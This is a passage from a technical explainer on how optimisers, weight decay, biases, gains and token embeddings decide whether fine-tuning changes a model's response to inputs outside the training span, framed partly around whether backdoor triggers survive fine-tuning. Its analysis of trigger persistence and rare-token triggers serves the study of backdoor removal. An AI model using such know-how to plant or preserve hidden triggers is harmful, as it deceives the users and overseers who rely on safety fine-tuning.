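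Wilson and colleagues took this as a warning about adaptive methods, and in their experiments on images and text these methods did worse on new data than SGD. But the minimum-norm solution is not guaranteed to suit the task, and a small change to the construction reverses the result. Shah, Basu and colleagues (2020), in *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression*, shrank the first feature to 1/32 of the label. With ten training examples, gradient descent then classified 63 per cent of new examples correctly and Adam 91 per cent. With fifty examples and a first feature of 1/8, the two were about equal, at 91 and 89 per cent. Shah and colleagues also trained four image networks and found that no optimiser was clearly best.

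In their theory of linear regression, the part of the weights inside the span converges to the same values as under gradient descent, given certain conditions on the scaling factors. The part outside grows while the model still makes errors on the training data and levels off as the errors disappear. This happened in the running example, where sign descent moved the output on u by 5 and then stopped. Vaswani and colleagues prove that projecting the finished solution onto the span removes the difference from gradient descent.

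### Matrix methods that stay in the span

AdaGrad originally used a full matrix, and the per-weight version is a cheap approximation to it. The full-matrix version sums the outer products of all past gradients and multiplies the current gradient g by

H^(−1/2), where H = Σ ggᵀ + εI

and I is the identity matrix. For linear regression, Vaswani and colleagues prove that this method stays in the span of the data and reaches the minimum-norm solution. They prove the same for Newton's method with damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity before inverting a matrix. The diagonal version of AdaGrad has no such guarantee.

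This is because H maps S to itself. If s lies in S, then Hs = Σ g(gᵀs) + εs is a combination of gradients and s, so it lies in S too. Since H is symmetric, H^(−1/2) also maps S to itself.

In the running example, if we ignore ε, the first gradient g = (3, 1) gives an H with 9 and 1 on the diagonal and 3 in the other two entries. The full-matrix step is proportional to g/√10, or about (0.95, 0.32), and does not change the output on u. The diagonal approximation ignores the two 3s and divides the entries of g by √9 and √1, which gives (1, 1). The 3s show that the two coordinates always rise and fall together in the data, and without them the method treats the coordinates as unrelated.

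In a network layer with several outputs, full-matrix AdaGrad treats all the weights as one long vector, and the same argument applies. But for a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, H would have about 280 trillion entries. Shampoo and K-FAC instead use two much smaller matrices, one on each side of the gradient. Shampoo's input-side matrix is a negative power of ΣGᵀG + εI, and K-FAC's is the inverse of the activation covariance plus damping. Both map S to itself for the same reason as H, so the update stays in the span whatever the output-side matrix is. K-FAC needs to compute its covariance from the fine-tuning data, because including activations from other text may make the matrix mix directions inside S with directions outside it.

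Muon is a newer optimiser for weight matrices. Its update depends on the singular value decomposition, which writes the momentum as

M = Σᵢ σᵢ pᵢqᵢᵀ

The pᵢ are perpendicular output directions and the qᵢ are perpendicular input directions, all of length 1, and each σᵢ is a positive number giving the size of that part of the update. Muon sets every σᵢ to 1. *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places Muon in a family of optimisers that raise each σᵢ to a power from 0 (Muon) to 1 (ordinary momentum). Every member uses the same input directions qᵢ, which lie in S because they span the row space of M.

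In practice, Muon approximates this result by repeated matrix multiplication. After scaling M to a standard size, it repeats

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

Optax, a library of optimisers, uses five passes by default, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.775 and c = 2.0315. Every term multiplies X on the output side, so the result stays in the span even when the approximation is crude.

### Muon's effect on weakly used directions

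Muon keeps weight updates within the span of the training inputs, as SGD does. But SGD makes only small updates in directions that the data hardly use, while Muon makes almost equally large updates in all the directions that the gradient contains.

Suppose the layer has two outputs and the batch has two examples. The first example has activation a = (3, 1) and error signal (1, 0), and the second has activation u = (1, −3) and error signal (0, 0.01). With a step size of 0.1, SGD changes the first output on a by −1 and the second output on u by −0.01. An exact Muon step changes each by −0.32. The hundredfold difference disappears because Muon discards the sizes of the gradient's two parts and keeps only their directions.

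Muon's approximation limits this effect. Each pass multiplies a small singular value by at most 3.4445, so five passes multiply it by at most about 485. A weak part of the gradient can therefore stay small even if it isn't exactly zero. For example, a part with a millionth of the total size stays below 0.0005, while the large parts end up near 1.

In *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods*, Sincari, Gheorghe and Barbalau (2026) measured how evenly Muon and AdamW (Adam with a modified form of weight decay) spread their updates across directions. They fine-tuned T5-Large, a language model, through low-rank adapters (small trainable matrices added to frozen weights) of rank 8. On a scale from 1 (a single direction dominates) to 8 (eight directions are equally strong), each AdamW update scored between 1.4 and 1.8, and each Muon update scored about 7.

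These scores measure how many directions an update uses, not whether those directions lie inside the span S. For example, Adam's first step on one token is proportional to sign(δ)sign(a)ᵀ, which has rank one but still leaves S, while a Muon update can use many directions and stay inside S.

### Weight decay shrinks every direction

Weight decay breaks span confinement under any optimiser, because decay of strength λ multiplies W by (1 − ηλ) at each step. If the optimiser passes the test, its own updates do nothing to u, and after k steps

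Wₖu = (1 − ηλ)ᵏ W₀u

Weight decay shrinks the response to u without changing its direction. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a weight decay of 0.1 and 10,000 steps, the response shrinks by about 1 per cent. If the learning rate falls to zero on a cosine schedule, which halves its average, the response shrinks by about half a per cent. Weight decay alone will not remove a behaviour in fine-tuning of this length unless the behaviour is already close to failing.

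Pretraining uses much higher learning rates than fine-tuning. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) lists a peak rate of 0.005 and a weight decay of 0.1 for a small language model trained with Muon. At those values, 10,000 steps would leave less than 1 per cent of the layer's response to a direction absent from the training inputs. Long pretraining can therefore remove almost all of the response to such directions, while fine-tuning mostly preserves the response it starts with.

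The form of the weight decay matters a great deal for Adam. Older implementations use L2 regularisation, which adds λW to the gradient before Adam rescales it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that this makes the decay uneven across weights, and recommends AdamW, which applies the decay separately from the rescaled gradient. The most extreme case is a weight whose input coordinate is always zero. Its only gradient is λW, which Adam scales up to a full step of about η towards zero as long as λW is well above ε. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a weight of 0.02 would reach zero in about 2,000 steps. Under AdamW with λ = 0.1, it would lose 0.2 per cent of its value in that time.

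Shah and colleagues prove that, with L2 regularisation, SGD and adaptive methods converge to the same solution for a linear model, whatever the starting weights, and that this solution has no component outside the span. It would therefore contain neither the changes Adam makes outside the span nor the pretrained response to u. But under SGD the component outside the span shrinks on a timescale of 1/(ηλ) steps, which is a million steps for the fine-tuning values above.

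### Which optimisers do developers use?

AdamW is still the standard choice for fine-tuning language models. Qu and colleagues describe Adam as the dominant optimiser for both pretraining and fine-tuning. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used AdamW for their main experiments, which covered models from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. The exact theorem therefore does not apply to most current fine-tuning runs, and the size of the resulting leak outside the span needs to be measured in each model.

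Muon is the main alternative. Developers have used it to pretrain very large models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, and PyTorch now includes it. *MeqMuon* (2026) explains that Muon updates only the two-dimensional weight matrices in hidden layers, while AdamW updates the embeddings, the output layer and one-dimensional parameters such as normalisation gains.

The evidence on fine-tuning with Muon is mixed. O'Neill and colleagues got slightly lower validation loss than with AdamW on all four of their datasets, with no difference in judged quality. Qu and colleagues found that Muon did worse than Adam when the model had been pretrained with Adam. After fine-tuning on mathematics, Llama 2-7B solved 61.7 per cent of test problems with Adam and 57.4 per cent with Muon, though the gap almost vanished with low-rank adapters. In a smaller experiment, a model pretrained with Muon did better when they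 also fine-tuned it with Muon. If that holds for large models, wider use of Muon in pretraining should lead more people to fine-tune with it, which would keep more weight updates inside the span, at least for the hidden-layer matrices.

Plain SGD generally performs poorly in supervised fine-tuning of transformers, but it may be good enough for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models on problems with automatically checkable answers. On mathematics, with answers limited to about 3,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B averaged 55.8 per cent with SGD and 55.6 with AdamW. SGD's total weight changes also had a much lower effective rank than AdamW's, and adding momentum to SGD made almost no difference to that rank. This fits the distinction between summing gradients, as SGD does with or without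 momentum, and rescaling their entries, as AdamW does.

Even SGD may not satisfy the theorem exactly on real hardware. They also found that SGD changed only 0.02 to 0.46 per cent of the weights. In exact arithmetic, an outer product with a dense activation changes nearly every weight in the rows it affects, so most of the changes must have been too small to register. Computers store weights with limited precision, and a change far smaller than the weight can be lost to rounding. If rounding removes some entries of a row's update and keeps others, the remaining update no longer points along the activation. In the running example, losing the smaller entry of −(0.3, 0.1) would leave −(0.3, 0), which changes the output on u by −0.3.

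## Why do biases and normalisation gains affect every input?

Fine-tuning can change biases and normalisation gains as well as weight matrices. A model applies the same biases and gains to every input, so training them can change its response to directions outside the training span, even with plain gradient descent.

### The bias gradient

A linear layer with a bias computes

y = Wa + b

Raising bᵢ by a small amount raises yᵢ by the same amount, whatever a is, so the derivative of the loss with respect to bᵢ is δᵢ. Over a batch,

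∂L/∂b = Σₜ δₜ

The activations do not appear in this formula. You can also append a 1 to every activation vector and treat b as an extra column of W. The gradient is still a sum of outer products, now δₜ(aₜ, 1)ᵀ, but the last coordinate is 1 for every input, so no input is orthogonal to that coordinate's direction.

In the running example, with error signal 1 and step size 0.1, the first step lowers the bias by 0.1, so the output on u = (1, −3) falls by 0.1 even though the weight update doesn't change it. If training starts from weights (1, −3) and a bias of 0 and continues until the output on a = (3, 1) reaches 10, the bias ends at 0.91 and the output on u rises from 10 to 10.91.

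Span confinement still holds for the enlarged activations, but an input x is now sure to keep its old output only if aₜ·x = −1 for every training activation aₜ, because the weight and bias changes then cancel. Bouros and Liavas use the enlarged form in their attack on federated learning. They divide each row of the weight gradient by the matching entry of the bias gradient, which gives a weighted sum of the private inputs whose coefficients add up to 1. This narrows the attacker's search further.

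For a single example, the bias supplies only 1/(‖a‖² + 1) of the change in output. That is 1/11 in the running example, but about 1/4,097 for an activation with 4,096 coordinates of size about 1. The share can grow with the number of tokens, because the bias update adds up all their error signals. If 1,600 such tokens have mutually orthogonal activations and the same error signal, the bias supplies 28 per cent of the change on each of them. If half the error signals have the opposite sign, they cancel and the bias does not change.

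A shift on every input does not necessarily weaken a backdoor. If a is an ordinary prompt and u is what the trigger adds, the bias moves the outputs on a and a + u equally, so the trigger still makes the same difference to this layer's output. The shift can matter downstream, for example if it keeps a neuron below its firing threshold even when the trigger is present. That shift would have to come from an earlier layer, because a ReLU neuron that is inactive on every fine-tuning token has an error signal of zero, so its own bias does not change.

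### The gain gradient

Let n be the normalised vector and g the gains. The next linear layer computes

y = W(g ⊙ n)

where ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates. Gain gⱼ multiplies nⱼ, which reaches output i through the weight Wᵢⱼ, so for one token

∂L/∂gⱼ = nⱼ Σᵢ Wᵢⱼδᵢ

Updating the gains by Δg changes the output for any normalised input x by W diag(Δg) x, where diag(Δg) is the diagonal matrix with the entries of Δg on its diagonal. The outer product δaᵀ maps every vector orthogonal to a to zero, but diag(Δg) maps a vector to zero only if the gains for all its nonzero coordinates are unchanged.

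Suppose the following weights are (1, 2), both gains are 1, the normalised input is (3, 1), the error signal is 1 and the step size is 0.1. (Real normalisation would shorten the input, which only rescales the result.) The gain gradient is (3 × 1, 1 × 2) = (3, 2), so the gains change by −(0.3, 0.2). The output on u = (1, −3) changes by

1 × (−0.3) × 1 + 2 × (−0.2) × (−3) = +0.9

Unlike a bias update, the gain update has changed the trigger's own contribution. With the new gains, the training input reaches W as (2.1, 0.8) and u reaches it as (0.7, −2.4). The dot product of these vectors is −0.45 instead of 0, so the next update to W will also change the output on u.

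For a layer with one output and gains of 1, the change on an input x is −ηδ Σⱼ wⱼ²nⱼxⱼ. If all the weights wⱼ have the same magnitude, this is proportional to n·x, so it is zero when x is orthogonal to n. Weights of (1, 1) or (1, −1) in the following layer would have left the output on u unchanged. With several outputs, the change on inputs orthogonal to n is zero for every possible error signal only if the columns of W are identical up to sign, and no useful layer has such columns.

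Partial cancellation is more realistic. If the weights of a one-output layer are independent and normally distributed, the output change on a typical orthogonal input is about √(2/d) times that on the training input, or 2 per cent for d = 4,096. This fraction is larger when a few very large coordinates dominate both inputs.

In principle, a gain directly before a linear layer is redundant, because W diag(g) is just another matrix. But *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* reports that removing the gains from a small Llama-type model raised its final loss by about 0.028, or 0.015 after retuning the learning rate. The paper attributes the difference to gains speeding up learning in the columns of W that already have large weights.

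### Which models have biases and gains?

LayerNorm, the older normalisation method, has both a gain and a bias. RMSNorm has only a gain. Llama, Mistral and Qwen all use RMSNorm, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

The older families GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2 and OPT have biases in their feed-forward blocks and their LayerNorms. Google left both out of PaLM in 2022 to make training more stable, and Qwen2.5, TinyLlama and SmolLM2 also have neither. Qwen2.5 still has biases in its attention query, key and value projections, but Qwen3 does not.

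Nearly all language models have normalisation gains. The first OLMo model had none, but OLMo 2 has them, as the blogger lucaslingle notes in *Parametric or Nonparametric RMSNorm?*. Llama has gains before each block, while Gemma 3 also has them after each block and on the queries and keys. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes gains before and after each block and before the output matrix. Each gain after a block scales one coordinate of the block's output for every input, and no neighbouring matrix can absorb it.

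Gains make up a tiny part of a model, such as 80,640 of the 1.03 billion parameters in one Llama-type example. Full fine-tuning usually trains them, but fine-tuning with low-rank adapters often doesn't. The adapter experiments in *Dr. Post-Training* (2026), for example, freeze all normalisation layers.

### How weights can act as a bias

A layer without a bias can still shift its output for almost every input, because the activations in a language model have a large component in common. Let μ be the average training activation and write each activation as aₜ = μ + rₜ. The weight gradient becomes

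Σₜ δₜaₜᵀ = (Σₜ δₜ)μᵀ + Σₜ δₜrₜᵀ

The first term is the bias gradient multiplied by μᵀ. It changes the output on an input x by −η(μ·x) Σₜ δₜ. If x is μ plus a vector orthogonal to μ, then μ·x = ‖μ‖², and the output shifts as if the layer had a bias trained with learning rate η‖μ‖². This is consistent with span confinement because μ lies in the training span. But it means that hardly any complete input is orthogonal to the span, even if the part that a trigger adds is.

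Estimates of the common component's size vary. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports average cosine similarities between random activations of 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the model. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) reports that the mean vector in Phi-2 was 33 to 44 per cent as long as a typical residual-stream vector, which implies an average cosine of about 0.1 to 0.2. Tuomi left out the first 16 tokens of each document, where some of the largest shared values occur, and this may explain part of the gap.

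Even in Phi-2, which has explicit biases, the common component supplies most of the constant offset to feed-forward neurons. Most of these neurons are inactive on most tokens, and Tuomi traced this to the product of each neuron's input weights with the mean activation. This product was typically about 50 times as large as the neuron's explicit bias. Removing the common component from the residual stream at one layer made strong neuron activations about nine times as frequent, while removing an equally large random component had little effect.

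The factor ‖μ‖² may explain why training stores these constants in the weights even when biases are available. The mean input to Phi-2's feed-forward blocks has a length between 6.6 and 10.1, so the factor is 44 to 102 under plain gradient descent. In Pythia-410M, the explicit biases stayed at or below about 0.04 throughout training, while the products of weights and mean activation reached 0.84 to 0.95. The two OPT models were exceptions because their LayerNorm biases almost exactly cancelled the common component's effect.

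The substitute bias does not affect every possible input. The mean activation for ordinary prose had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.98 with the mean for other prose, 0.76 to 0.84 with the mean for code, and only 0.02 to 0.05 with the mean for a single repeated token. Repeating a single token is an extreme case, and repeating a sequence of four different tokens was enough to return the normalisation to its usual scale. The activations for a prompt with a trigger phrase in otherwise normal text would therefore almost certainly contain the common component.

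Attention can also act as a bias. In many language models, a few coordinates take very large, nearly constant values, mostly at the first token. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), these massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. Later tokens attend heavily to the first token, and the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes the result as a fixed bias in the attention output. If fine-tuning changes how the value matrix responds to the first token, it changes that bias for nearly every prompt.

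*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that massive activations do not form when the architecture supplies explicit attention biases. Other components common to all inputs are harder to replace with a bias. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) reports that adding a learnable bias to a small model's output stage shortened the model's mean vector by only 6 per cent.

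Fine-tuning shifts outputs further along the common component when the error signals add up than when they cancel. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, found that activations in Qwen3-0.6B had a strong mean that grew during pretraining, while the error signals had a much weaker mean. Much of the bias-like update therefore probably cancels on varied data.

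With narrow data, by contrast, every example pushes the model towards the same subject. This fits the constant shifts that *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* detected on unrelated text. Replacing the shifted component with its value in the original model raised the loss on the fine-tuning data, but lowered it on ordinary text in two of three models. Broad chat training left little or no detectable shift.

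### Training only the biases

Fine-tuning only the biases shows how much a constant shift can do by itself. *BEFT* (Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar, 2025) compared tuning the query, key and value biases in the attention block of BERT, an older language model. A key bias has no effect because it adds the same number to all of a token's attention scores, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. A value bias is added unchanged to the attention output because the attention weights sum to 1. With little training data, tuning value biases gave an average score of 64.5 across nine language tasks, compared with 57.8 for query biases and 53.5 for key biases.

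On one of those tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another, training the value biases (0.01 per cent of the parameters) gave 58.5 per cent accuracy, and full fine-tuning gave 57.5 per cent. The difference is within the variation between runs, and neither result is far above chance, since the task has two possible answers.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics gives more striking results. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, froze all the original weights and trained one vector per layer, which the model added to the residual stream at every token. These are the accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems:

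| Model | Before training | One vector per layer | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% |

They conclude that the models already had the necessary skills and that training only amplified them. Part of the gain probably came simply from learning the answer format that the reward required.

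A follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), shows that the mechanism can be simple. A single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B closed more than half of the gap to full training. It worked mainly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To", and appending "To" to the untrained model's prompt gave about three quarters of the same improvement. Vectors at earlier layers produced a shift that was nearly the same for all tokens one layer later (average cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the mean shift) but varied more after further layers.

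In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used activation shifts to come within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of full fine-tuning's accuracy with 0.04 per cent of the parameters. These shifts can depend on the input, so the result does not measure what a bias alone can do.

### Training only the gains

In *Tuning LayerNorm in Attention*, Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2023) taught Llama-family models to work with images. In one version, they first trained the component that feeds images into the model, then trained only the normalisation layers, which hold at most 0.004 per cent of the parameters. With Vicuna-7B, this scored 79.8 on a standard image-captioning test, against 67.5 for full fine-tuning and 63.9 for low-rank adapters. But with Llama-2-Chat-7B, it scored 372 on a test of visual perception, against 805 for full fine-tuning. They chose each method's learning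 rate by its performance on a captioning task, which may have favoured captioning.

Gains seem to work best as small corrections to weights that already fit. *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization* (2026) replaced a model's LayerNorms with RMSNorms and trained only the new gains for 100 steps. When the new gains were initialized from the old ones, training cut the KL divergence from the original model (a measure of how much the two models' predictions differ) from 4.03 to 0.27. With random initial gains, it fell only from 38.72 to 35.28.

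## What happens to the embeddings of tokens missing from the fine-tuning data?

If a token never occurs in the fine-tuning data, its vector in the embedding table gets a gradient of exactly zero, and Adam's update from that gradient is also zero. But nearly every training step changes every token's vector in the unembedding matrix, which produces the token scores. Many models use a single matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so in those models the embeddings of missing tokens change too.

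### One coordinate per token

You can write the table lookup as a linear layer. Represent each token by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at that token's own coordinate and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a matrix by a one-hot vector picks out one column. (Software usually stores these columns as rows, so researchers call a token's vector its row.)

The one-hot vectors of different tokens are orthogonal, so the training span consists of the coordinates of the tokens that occur in the data. If eᵥ is the row for token v, its gradient is

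∂L/∂eᵥ = Σ δₜ, over the positions t where the input token is v

The gradient for a token's embedding is a sum over that token's occurrences in the fine-tuning data. For an absent token this sum is zero, so gradient updates leave its embedding unchanged. This also holds under Adam, because the token's coordinate is zero in every training input. Every absent token's one-hot input is orthogonal to the span of the training inputs, whereas in deeper layers hardly any complete input is.

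Small datasets leave out many tokens. If the vocabulary has 131,072 tokens and the dataset is 50,000 tokens long, at least 81,072 input embedding rows receive no gradient.

An unusual phrase, such as a backdoor's trigger, may contain no absent tokens, because it can consist entirely of common ones. A small change in spelling, however, can produce a rare token. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "fort awesome", which a model correctly linked to an icon library. Without the space, the string becomes a single token, and the model described a fort-building game instead.

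### The output matrix changes for every token

The unembedding matrix has a row wᵢ for each token i, and the token's score is the dot product of wᵢ with the final vector h. If token i is never the correct answer, its error signal is just its predicted probability, and the gradient of its row is

∂L/∂wᵢ = Σₜ pᵢₜhₜ

where pᵢₜ is the probability that the model gives token i at position t. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so the row keeps changing. Span confinement still applies to this matrix, but it protects directions that the final vectors h never use. It does not protect individual tokens.

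*Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2021) splits the gradient for a rare token's embedding into three parts. One pulls the embedding towards contexts where the token is correct. The other two push it away from contexts where the correct token is a common one or another rare one. A token missing from the fine-tuning data is only pushed away, because it is never the correct token.

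Researchers trained a small transformer from scratch with the embedding rows of the rarest 20 per cent of tokens frozen. The token vectors then pointed in more varied directions, with a measure of evenness rising from 0.29 to 0.74 on a scale of 0 to 1. But perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on rare tokens rose from 814 to 3,018, because freezing also removed the useful pull from those tokens' own contexts. Rare-token perplexity was almost ten times lower when only the push from common tokens' contexts was blocked than when that push was left in place.

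During fine-tuning, SGD usually makes only tiny updates to the output embeddings of absent tokens, because a good model already gives these tokens very low probabilities. Adam can make the updates much larger. Suppose an absent token has probability 10⁻⁷ at every position and one entry of the hidden state h averages 1. With learning rate η, SGD changes the corresponding weight by 10⁻⁷η, while Adam's first step, with ε = 10⁻⁸, changes it by 0.91η.

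### Tied embeddings

Models with tied embeddings use the same matrix for input and output. The guarantee that an absent token's input embedding stays unchanged therefore fails, because the output gradient updates that row too.

Tying saves memory, which matters most in small models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) notes that Qwen3 ties its embeddings in models of up to 4 billion parameters and keeps them separate in models of 8 billion or more. Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 also keep them separate, while the Gemma models tie them.

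Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied version of OLMo-1B and found that the output side supplied about 70 per cent of the shared matrix's gradient norm over the first 1,000 steps. In an untied version, the output rows had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with their starting values after 20,000 steps, against 0.87 for the input rows. These figures are from pretraining, and the balance may be different in fine-tuning. But when a token is absent from the fine-tuning data, its row in a tied matrix gets its whole gradient from the output side.

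It also supplies nearly the same gradient to every absent token, which can make their rows alike. Take two absent tokens, i and j, and train with plain gradient descent and L2 regularisation of strength λ. One step turns the difference wᵢ − wⱼ into

(1 − ηλ)(wᵢ − wⱼ) − η · average of (pᵢ − pⱼ)h

The first term shrinks the difference, and the second is small when both probabilities are small. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, prove that the length of the difference grows by a factor of at most

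1 − ηλ + ηr²p

where r is the maximum length of h and p is the highest probability that the model gives either token on the training data. The rows therefore move closer together whenever r²p is below λ. If h has 4,096 entries of size about 1 and λ is 0.1, p has to be below about 0.000024. The proof doesn't cover AdamW, but Lazić and colleagues saw the same collapse when they trained small models with it. If the model normalised its final vector, the rows became more alike even without weight decay.

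Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 tokens that Google deliberately left unused so that developers could give them a meaning later. In the instruction-tuned models, which Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions, Lazić and colleagues measured these average cosine similarities:

| Model | Between unused tokens | Between ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 4B | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 12B | 0.23 | 0.02 |
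| 27B | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The 1B model was then fine-tuned on logic problems with 80 symbols. It reached about 90 per cent accuracy within 500 steps when the symbols were adjectives or letters, but needed about 5,000 steps when they were unused tokens. The similarity of the unused tokens' embedding rows may explain the delay, but adjectives and letters also benefited from pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the collapse.

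In the 4B model, the average similarity between unused tokens fell from 0.43 before instruction tuning to 0.33 after it, so their rows must have changed, although the tokens presumably never occurred in the tuning data. The fall also shows that the collapse does not always continue during fine-tuning. In the 1B model, the embeddings of some HTML tags and symbols from non-Latin scripts did become more similar, with one pair's similarity rising from −0.04 to 0.27. Lazić and colleagues suspect that these tokens were rare or absent in the tuning data, but they could not check.

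### Weight decay can shrink an unused row to almost nothing

When the input and output embedding matrices are separate, an absent token's input row changes mainly through AdamW's weight decay, which multiplies the row by (1 − ηλ) at every step. The effect is small in fine-tuning but can be very large over a long pretraining run.

*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) tested the formula on OLMoE-1B-7B, a model with public training data. The model has 251 input embedding rows shorter than 10⁻⁶, while ordinary rows have lengths between 0.11 and 0.60. None of the 251 corresponding tokens occurred in a 364-million-token sample of the training data. Of the 251 rows, 250 have lengths between 3.23 × 10⁻¹² and 3.50 × 10⁻¹².

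OLMoE's training took about 1.22 million steps, with a peak learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ and a weight decay of 0.1. The product of learning rate and weight decay, summed over the published schedule, is 26 to 27, so a row with no gradient should shrink by a factor of about e⁻²⁶ to e⁻²⁷. The measured factor is e⁻²⁶·³, and the rows' lengths vary by 1.6 per cent, as expected from random initialisation. Both figures suggest that weight decay alone changed these rows during pretraining. The sample covered less than 0.01 per cent of the training data, so it can't show on its own that the tokens never occurred. The remaining row, at 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, may belong to a token that did occur.

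A controlled experiment supports this explanation. Liu and colleagues trained four small models with 500 tokens missing from the data. With separate input and output embedding matrices and weight decay, all 500 input rows shrank by a factor that matched the prediction to five significant digits. Tying the matrices or switching off weight decay for the embeddings kept the rows at their normal size.

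The same pattern appears in released models. Liu and colleagues searched 291 repositories for near-zero rows belonging to tokens that ordinary text can produce. They found such rows in 67 of the 190 untied models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and in none of the 101 tied models. Fine-tuned versions of the affected models inherit these rows.

A near-zero row usually causes no problem in a transformer, because the first attention block adds normal-sized vectors from earlier tokens. It does cause problems in architectures such as Mamba, which replace some or all of the attention with a running summary of the text so far. Many of them multiply this summary by a factor that depends on the current token, and a near-zero vector makes that factor nearly zero. The residual stream then stays tiny for several layers. Normalisation scales tiny vectors up, and it can also multiply the gradient by as much as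 1,000 at each of these layers.

The gradient can exceed 10³⁰. Standard clipping code squares each entry to compute the norm, and the square is too large for 32-bit arithmetic, so the computed norm is infinite. The code then divides by this norm, which sets every gradient in the model to zero. When Liu and colleagues continued pretraining Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, an NVIDIA model, on Telugu text, this happened on about 20 per cent of steps. The affected rows stayed frozen even though their tokens were now in the data. Clipping the embedding gradient separately, with higher precision, repaired each row the first time its token appeared and lowered the final perplexity from 13.44 to 13.04.

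### Why a zero gradient doesn't always freeze a row

Developers sometimes set the gradients of certain rows to zero to keep those rows fixed. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (Benki, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this failed, when the team added 32,000 tokens for Indian languages to a larger Nemotron model. They wanted to train only the new rows, but AdamW's weight decay still acted on the old ones, which drifted by about 4 per cent over 8,000 steps. English scores fell to near-random levels while the training loss looked normal.

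Benki and colleagues stopped the drift by saving the old rows before each step and restoring them afterwards. The drift may not have caused the whole drop in English scores. The scores recovered only partly with training on Indian languages alone, and returned to their earlier level in a run that also included 10 per cent English text. Benki and colleagues point out that they ran these tests for debugging, not as a controlled comparison.

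Momentum can also change a row in steps where its token does not occur. According to the source notes for Adam in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, the optimiser applies momentum even to embedding rows that the current batch didn't use. Suppose a token appears once, late in a long run, and Adam's averages for its row were zero until then. With the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, each weight in the row moves by about 3.2η in that step and about 29η more over the following steps. TensorFlow also offers a "lazy" version of Adam, which updates the averages only for rows in the current batch.

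For a token that never occurs in the fine-tuning data, momentum matters only if the developer reuses the optimiser state from earlier training.

### How researchers find under-trained tokens

Developers often build the vocabulary and train the model on different text, so some tokens are rare or absent even in pretraining. A famous example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which caused strange outputs in several models. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) develops methods for finding such tokens from the model's weights.

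To find unused tokens in untied models, researchers look for input embeddings with small norms. In tied models, they average the output embeddings of tokens known to be unused, then look for others that point in a similar direction. *MUTANT* (2025) uses this second method and adds dummy tokens that never occur in training, which gives a reliable reference point.

Land and Bartolo compared their indicators with the token counts of OLMo v1.7 and found a strong correlation from the rarest tokens to the most common. They also prompted the model to repeat each token, and counted those it gave a probability below 1 per cent as under-trained. Of the 49,575 tokens tested, 191 were under-trained by this measure, and 175 of those were among the 2 per cent with the most suspicious weights. Across the models they examined, severely under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary.

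The length of a row is informative only if you know how the developer applied weight decay. GPT-NeoX and Pythia decay only the weights that a batch uses, so their unused rows are short but not close to zero. The first OLMo model was trained without weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to use its output rows instead.

Common tokens don't necessarily have the longest embedding rows. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, found about 936 very short rows in OpenAI's open-weight model and attributed them to weight decay on tokens that never occurred in training. But some obscure tokens, such as phrases from Chinese spam websites, had unusually long rows, which Finke could not fully explain.

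Behavioural tests find many more problem tokens. Tang and colleagues asked ten models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies, and on average 14.9 per cent of tokens failed at least one test. These failures include much more than under-trained tokens, because a model can use a common word correctly and still miscount its letters.

### The rest of the network still changes

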